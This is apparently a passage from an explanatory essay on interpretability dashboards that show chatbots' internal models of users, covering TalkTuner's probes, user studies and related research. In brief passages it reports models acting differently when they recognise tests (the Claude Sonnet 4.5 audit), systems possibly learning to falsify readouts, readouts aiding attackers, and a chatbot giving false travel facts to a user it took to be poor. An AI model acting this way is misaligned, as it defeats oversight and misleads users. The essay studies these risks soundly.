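A display that reads "some schooling" would give her reason to be suspicious, and if she could change the reading and ask again, she could test that suspicion. The What-If Tool let analysts make the same kind of comparison if they supplied a model and a dataset, but with a dashboard, anyone talking to a chatbot could do so. The TalkTuner researchers chose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status partly because these influence decisions on college admissions, hiring, loans and insurance.

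Some differences in treatment are fair. Medical advice, for example, should depend on age. The dashboard can show a user that an answer depends on what the system has inferred about her, but she still has to decide whether it should. She also cannot tell from her own conversations how the system treats a whole group. Somebody has to collect many cases to find that out, and the 2024 slides include the question of whether dashboards might be a chance to "democratize audits".

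### The authors' own doubts

Viégas and Wattenberg raise many of the objections themselves. A gender reading may be relevant to clothing advice, yet designers may still need to hide it because automatic guesses about gender cause many problems. An accurate estimate of a programmer's skill might reassure one person and insult another. They suggest three questions from a well-known saying as possible criteria for what to show: "Is it true? Is it necessary? Is it kind?" They leave the rest to experiment. But the criteria conflict where the fairness case for dashboards is strongest. If a chatbot gives someone worse answers because it represents her as uneducated, the reading she most needs to see is also unkind, and hiding it would not stop the network from using it.

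Another worry is that the internal models may be unstable. On a Tesla's screen, nearby cars sometimes appear to jump between lanes while everyone is waiting at a traffic light. Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas argued in 2023 that this is useful because it reminds the driver that the system makes mistakes. For the same reason, they would let users see when the dashboard's reading of their gender flips.

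They advise against human-like imagery because a cartoon of the system's "emotions" or of the user would imply far more than the data justify. They prefer old-fashioned dials and lights, a style they call "steampunk", which would also remind people that they are using a machine. They do not try to settle whether a chatbot should call itself "I".

A readout could also help malicious users push a chatbot toward harmful output. The authors answer that a speedometer tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go, but is still worth having for safety in general. This comparison understates the risk, because a live readout could show an attacker which wording is working, while a speedometer does not make the car any faster. The authors do say that the problem needs further investigation.

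Finally, a system might learn to falsify the readout, or trick the user into telling it what the readout shows. The paper suggests a social norm against "telling a robot its own emotions", but this would help only when users might reveal the readout in conversation. If developers rewarded a system during training for readings that looked good, it could learn to produce them without behaving any better.

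Anthropic's experience shows that the technology is still far from reliable enough for this. According to Lindsey, the company runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions can contain false statements, for instance that a text mentions a particular king when it only refers to his dynasty. They therefore read for general themes and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring words. A lay user glancing at a warning light can't take these precautions, and a deception light that stays dark could create false confidence. Showing the User Model is easier to defend, because a wrong guess about someone's age usually does less harm than a missed deception.

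### From conjecture to policy

The 2023 essay calls its argument "tentative and untested" and bases it on "two conjectures". The authors had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a User Model or System Model in any large system. The 2025 version calls the conjectures "two ideas" and adds a section on whether dashboards are technically feasible. That section cites TalkTuner, which reads a User Model from the open chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B, and other research on controlling models through their internal representations. It also mentions displays by Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce.

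In places, Viégas and Wattenberg's wording became firmer than their evidence. In 2023 they "would speculate" that ChatGPT has a model of the user's gender in any language, and in 2025 they wrote that it "appears to have" one. They support both claims with the same footnote, where they invite English speakers to tell ChatGPT their name and ask it to write about them in the third person. This tests only behaviour, which their own remark about Markov chains had already shown to be inconclusive evidence of an internal model. TalkTuner doesn't fill the gap, because it examined a different model. They also give a new reason for calling the two models "universal", which is that "you can't have an interface without a system and a user". This is a good reason for designers to think about both, but it doesn't show that every network represents both.

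They became more cautious about how useful information about the System Model would be to users. In 2023, they wrote that it seemed "likely to be as important" as information about the User Model, but in 2025 they wrote that it "may be helpful". The change fits the evidence, since TalkTuner displays only the User Model.

In the 2025 article, Viégas and Wattenberg also treat instruments as a step toward control, as the artificial horizon and the altimeter were in early aviation. SMILY's sliders had already given doctors some control over an image search. The two also connect dashboards with regulation, much as speedometers are connected with speed limits. If some readings prove useful across many AI systems, they could become the basis for standards. Viégas and Wattenberg think that society will struggle to agree on limits if users never see anything of what happens inside these systems.

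Unlike speed, however, which means the same thing in every car, a probe's score for deception comes from one network and has no fixed meaning in another. Regulators would first need a common way to measure deception. Stability would matter too, but the revised article omits the 2023 discussion of unstable models. It also omits a suggestion that companies supply internal readings along with a chatbot's text, so that other developers could show them in their own products.

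### For experts or for everyone?

Viégas states the demand for public access most strongly. In *AI Dashboard Design*, the abstract of a December 2024 talk, she writes that interpretability can achieve its goal of making networks safer and more effective only if lay users as well as experts can use it. In *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a joint talk, she and Wattenberg make the milder claim that such transparency can help people work with AI "more effectively, safely, and enjoyably". The milder claim is easier to defend, because experts can find problems that affect users without showing those users a readout, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced the Russian replies to faulty data.

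Google DeepMind's interpretability team is pursuing a goal that specialists can work on alone. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explain that they have shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, goes well. They measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for this goal. Their leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When the auditors subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The audit took place before release, when the model had no ordinary users who could consult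 a dashboard.

Both programmes settle for partial understanding and favour simple methods. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes from the Sonnet audit that simple changes to activations worked better than more complex techniques. The DeepMind team also regrets spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable directions automatically and which the *Bridge* article had called exciting. The team had expected probes built with sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, but these probes mostly did not. TalkTuner is unaffected because it uses ordinary linear probes.

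Wattenberg also supports research for specialists. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Anthropic wants to explain the causes of misbehaviour to the public, which Lindsey gives as one reason for investing in interpretability. There, the company investigates and the public hears about it afterwards, whereas Viégas and Wattenberg want people to be able to look for themselves during the conversation. By DeepMind's standard, their proposal needs its own proxy task, such as testing whether people with a dashboard notice biased answers more often than people without one.

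## What happened when people tried such a dashboard?

With TalkTuner, the Harvard lab could test how people respond to such a dashboard. Its panel shows readings for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence level. Users can also set a trait themselves and see how the answers change.

### How TalkTuner reads a user

To train probes, Chen and colleagues needed many conversations with users whose traits they knew, so they had a language model play users with traits assigned in advance. They ran these synthetic conversations through LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's open chatbot, and trained linear probes on its activations, one for each category of each trait. Age, for example, has four categories: child, adolescent, adult and older adult. In the slides for their 2024 lecture, Viégas and Wattenberg report that a linear classifier on the middle layers distinguished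 upper from lower socioeconomic status with 97 percent accuracy, and that they found the other three traits in the same way.

That figure is for simulated users. A language model playing a wealthy person may hint at that wealth in every message, but real people rarely make their circumstances so obvious.

Each trait has two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, which supply the display, the program adds the start of a sentence about the user's trait to the conversation and takes the activations at the point where the network would name the category. The "control" probes use the activations at the end of the user's own message, and their directions worked better for changing the chatbot's answers. When a user sets a trait, the program changes the activations *x* while the network runs:

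*x*′ = *x* + *N* · *θ*

Here *θ* is the control probe's direction for the chosen category and *N* is the strength of the push. The dashboard's display and controls therefore use different directions in the network. A successful push along *θ* shows that the control direction affects the output, but it is only indirect evidence about the direction the display uses.

### The Rolls-Royce test

If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classifies the user as wealthy. It might be detecting the user's wealth, or just a word associated with wealth. In the slides, Viégas and Wattenberg call this the question of "a world model or a word model".

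To separate the two, they listed car brands from cheap (Kia) to expensive (Rolls-Royce) and put each into two sentences: "I have a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car". Only the first is evidence about the user's own money. They also tried "My dad has a … car", a subtler case because a father's car is some evidence about his child's circumstances. They concluded that the probe does track the user.

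How much the reading rises with the price of the car matters more here than the reading itself. A probe that only added up word associations could score the two sentences differently, since "George" and "friend" have associations too, but replacing a Kia with a Rolls-Royce would raise the score by the same amount in both. If a higher price raises the score less when the car belongs to a stranger, the network must have combined the brand with the owner.

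This bears on whether the User Model is "learned" by the 2025 definition, which requires that nothing equally simple could compute it from the input. The car test is good evidence that the model's representation of socioeconomic status is learned, though it covers only one kind of clue. The other traits are more doubtful, because a list of telltale words might be enough to guess someone's gender or age. The slides include no results from a probe trained on the words alone, and no comparison with an untrained copy of the network like the one that made the Othello result convincing.

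### The missing flights

The evidence is better for the "causal" condition, which requires the representation to affect the output. The researchers asked the chatbot 30 questions per trait under different settings and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers fitted the setting, which they usually did.

In the slides' main example, a user who lives in Boston asks for the best way to get to Hawaii for a vacation. With socioeconomic status set to "middle", the chatbot recommends flying and mentions plenty of airlines with "direct or connecting flights". With the status set to "low", it answers that "unfortunately" there are no direct flights from Boston, and suggests a layover in Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle.

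The question is the same in both cases, and whether a direct flight exists does not depend on the passenger's income, so at least one of the answers is false. Nothing in the "low" answer would lead its reader to suspect this. Pointing the poorer user to cheaper fares would have been ordinary tailoring, and perhaps welcome. In *Inside the Black Box*, an article for the Berkman Klein Center (Weaver, 2025), Wattenberg describes the chatbot as "exactly the same system that gives diametrically opposed answers" depending on whom it is talking to. He says this can be an effective way to tailor answers, but also a problematic one.

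A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so the 30 questions are stronger evidence than the anecdote. Any large disturbance to the activations can change what a chatbot writes, so it would also be useful to push them equally hard in a random direction and compare the results. The slides don't include this comparison.

### Nineteen users

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to try three versions of the interface: the chatbot alone, with readings, and with both readings and controls.

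After six turns of conversation, the readings matched the participants' actual traits 78 percent of the time. Across all turns, 70.4 percent of men's readings were correct, compared with 58.6 percent of women's. With so few people, a few unusual conversations could explain part of that gap. The network may also default to a male user until the conversation indicates a woman. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that three newer open models defaulted to a male, European, middle-income user, although they think the conversations they used probably shaped that result.

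A reading can be wrong about the user but still accurately show how the chatbot represents her. If the network represents a woman as a man, a panel that shows "male" correctly predicts that the chatbot will recommend a suit. The 78 percent figure therefore combines two possible errors, the network's wrong inferences about users and the probe's wrong readings of the network. The second kind is worse for a dashboard because a user can spot and correct a wrong inference about herself, but a faulty probe would mislead her about what the chatbot will do.

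The participants were "extremely interested", according to the slides. Seven explicitly said that the dashboard made the system more transparent, according to Weaver. They liked testing it, and some found their own examples of biased answers by changing a trait and asking again. Five felt some discomfort. One disliked the thought of an AI "analyzing who I am behind the screen", and another worried that a chatbot would end up knowing far more than the panel showed. The dashboard displayed a User Model that the chatbot already had, and one participant said that if it was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

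Viégas and Wattenberg summarise the effect on trust as "wiser and more distrustful". Many people had not expected a chatbot to have a model of them, and it is reasonable to trust a system less after learning that a user's apparent income can change its answers. A fall in trust can be a success for a safety instrument. But the study can't show whether trust fell where the answers warranted it, because that would require comparing each person's trust with the quality of the answers they received.

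The sample was also highly educated. If nearly every participant has been to college, a network that always predicts "college" will look accurate, so the study hardly tested the education readings. The study also left out less educated users, who are the main concern of the fairness argument. It is still unknown whether they would notice the education reading, understand it or feel insulted by it.

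Weaver's account differs from the research in two details. It lists race among the traits displayed, but TalkTuner shows only the four named above. It also reports that the system became more accurate as more people used it, whereas the readings improved over the course of each conversation. The second difference matters for privacy because the prototype did not have to learn from one person to profile the next.

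### Zittrain's demand and the Berkman Klein workshop

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, tried the dashboard and wrote about it in The Atlantic. In the Slashdot post *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*, he described how weird it was to see the dials turn during a conversation. He concluded, as Weaver quotes him, that people could "ask or demand" that companies share basic information about what their models "believe" about users, and let users correct false impressions.

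He gives the example of an AI sales assistant at a car dealership that chats casually with a customer and by the end may have a firm and possibly accurate estimate of how much she is ready to spend. This is a harder case than Viégas's dress because an accurate estimate hurts the customer, and correcting a wrong one would only help the dealer. She would need to see the estimate and be able to erase it or stop the assistant from using it. The dealer has good reason not to offer this, which is why Zittrain speaks of demanding it.

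Viégas and Wattenberg also took the prototype to "Behind the Black Box", a 2025 workshop at the Berkman Klein Center. Participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple interface can obscure a complex system. Others feared that models could hide their biases under scrutiny, or that malicious people could use dashboards to harm others. The discussion led to proposals to study real conversations as well as synthetic ones, give users access to the traits a system infers about them, and create policy incentives for companies to open their models.

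Wattenberg said that nobody expects another human to arrive as a "tabula rasa", and that people should likewise treat AI as "something that has a point of view". On this view, a completely neutral chatbot is the wrong goal, and users need to know their chatbot's slant. The comparison with humans is in slight tension with his and Viégas's advice to avoid human-like imagery on the dashboard. It also leaves out that a person usually brings much the same point of view to everyone, while the chatbot in the Hawaii example changed its account of the facts depending on its model of the user.

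### Real conversations

Later research supports the workshop's first proposal. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on artificial clues also work on natural conversations. They added explicit statements and stereotypical hints about the user before 100 everyday requests, producing 15,000 examples covering 13 traits. They trained linear probes on the activations from these examples. They trained other probes on natural conversations, using the network's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as the target. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give rare categories the same weight as common ones.

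| Model | Trained on clues, tested on clues | Trained on clues, tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations, tested on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A near-perfect score on artificial data, including TalkTuner's 97 percent, is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe performs on real people. However, the researchers did not test TalkTuner's own probes, and its role-played dialogues are closer to real ones than a request with a clue added at the start. The comparison also favours the probes in the last column, because they were trained on the same kind of target that the test used.

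The same study raises the question of whether the controls change only the trait a user selects. Holmov and colleagues compress a network's activations into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy of the network that has not seen the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy answers questions about the user as the first did. In Llama, changing a trait through these 128 numbers altered the answers about it in 78 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for a simpler push on the full activations and 13 percent for a random push. But the 12 traits they had not meant to change also flipped in 37 percent of cases on average. If TalkTuner's controls behave similarly, a user who adjusts only the setting for her social class may also change what the network assumes about her education, and she could be wrong about which trait altered the answer.

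Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, addressed what counts as a correct reading in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They defined a model's "revealed belief" by its behaviour. They added a question to the conversation, such as where to renew a driver's license, and checked what the model's answer implied about the user. If the model named an office in Tokyo, it had treated the user as living in Japan. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's activations, using up to 109,000 synthetic examples.

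On real conversations, this decoder matched the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. This is direct evidence that detecting what a chatbot believes about a user is a different task from predicting the user's actual traits. TalkTuner's probes were trained on the traits assigned to simulated users, so they may have partly learned to predict those traits instead of the chatbot's beliefs.

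Choi and colleagues at Transluce also found that a question can easily distort the result. When they asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. The test that Viégas and Wattenberg propose for ChatGPT relies on a similar request. For real conversations, the Transluce team found only two requests that worked, and these worked only for gender and only on the smaller of the team's two models. Asking directly was less reliable with the larger model. The 70-billion-parameter model named the user's gender correctly in at most 26 percent of cases, while the decoder was correct in 47 percent.

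They also had trouble with control. A decoder that used a single middle layer could read a trait but hardly change the model's behaviour, and they needed all the layers to control it reliably. That fits the Harvard lab's decision to use separate probes for reading and control.

People also share devices, so a dashboard has to detect when someone else takes over. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a test with TalkTuner's four age groups on a small model, Llama-3.2 3B. The reading changed immediately if the new user was announced, and usually within about one turn if not.

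### Traits that no panel lists

A display with four traits can miss the ones that matter. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce and elsewhere gave models the names and email addresses of real people. Their main example was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. When the user was Askell rather than an ordinary user, 22 of 24 models predicted with less confidence that they would act as they had said, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. In Claude Sonnet 5, this confidence fell by 5 percentage points.

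The effects are modest, and the study measured behaviour rather than activations, but it still strengthens the case for examining models' internals. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 percent of its written reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent, although their behaviour still shifted. TalkTuner's panel would have shown Askell her age, gender, education and social class, but none of these would have explained the difference.

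Descriptions in ordinary language could cover traits outside the fixed list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their method reveals traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context allows a guess, without any probe for them. They built it for auditors, but also released versions for several open models and an interactive page where outsiders can try them. On a dashboard, a free description would need more care than a dial would, because the method tends to invent details.

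### A larger test at MIT

The MIT Media Lab ran a bigger user study on the other half of the proposal, the system's representation of itself. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built an interface for people who design their own chatbot companions. The user writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's personality. Before the first message, a circular chart predicts how empathetic, sycophantic or toxic the chatbot will be. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn compares this to a brain scan and says they chose the design stage because people can still prevent problems then.

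The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be warm or to be detached. They subtracted the average activations under one instruction from those under the other to get a direction *b* for the trait. They scored each new prompt by projecting its final activations *a* onto that direction, *s* = *a* · *b* / ‖*b*‖, and rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

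Eighty people recruited online designed a chatbot companion for emotional support. All of them predicted their chatbot's traits before about half were shown the chart. Their predictions differed significantly from the chart's scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected too much empathy and honesty and too little sycophancy. This supports the claim that users need help, but it assumes the scores are accurate, and some of the apparent errors may be the chart's rather than the users'. In a check on prompts written to show a trait at five different levels, the level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, about 56 percent for sycophancy and only 34 percent for hallucination.

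People who saw the dashboard rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But it had no measurable effect on what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the group without it. The two groups ended up with similar chatbots, and those who saw the dashboard felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Only trust differed, at 5.60 with the dashboard and 5.13 without it.

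That last result is fragile. It is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), the researchers compared the groups on many other questions, and the change in trust over the conversation did not differ between them. If it is real, it should concern anyone building dashboards, because people trusted the chatbot more without understanding it better. Trust in SMILY had also risen without a measurable gain in accuracy. TalkTuner's users, who became more wary, could change a reading and see the answer change, whereas the MIT chart showed a prediction but gave users no direct control over the activations. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this control explains the difference in trust.

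The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy and the ten-minute conversation too short. A harder test could measure whether the chart's warnings come true, as one did for a participant who had asked the chatbot for truth and honesty. The chart showed that the chatbot did not give them priority, and the chatbot then gave the participant false information. Karny and colleagues do not report how often the chart's other warnings came true.
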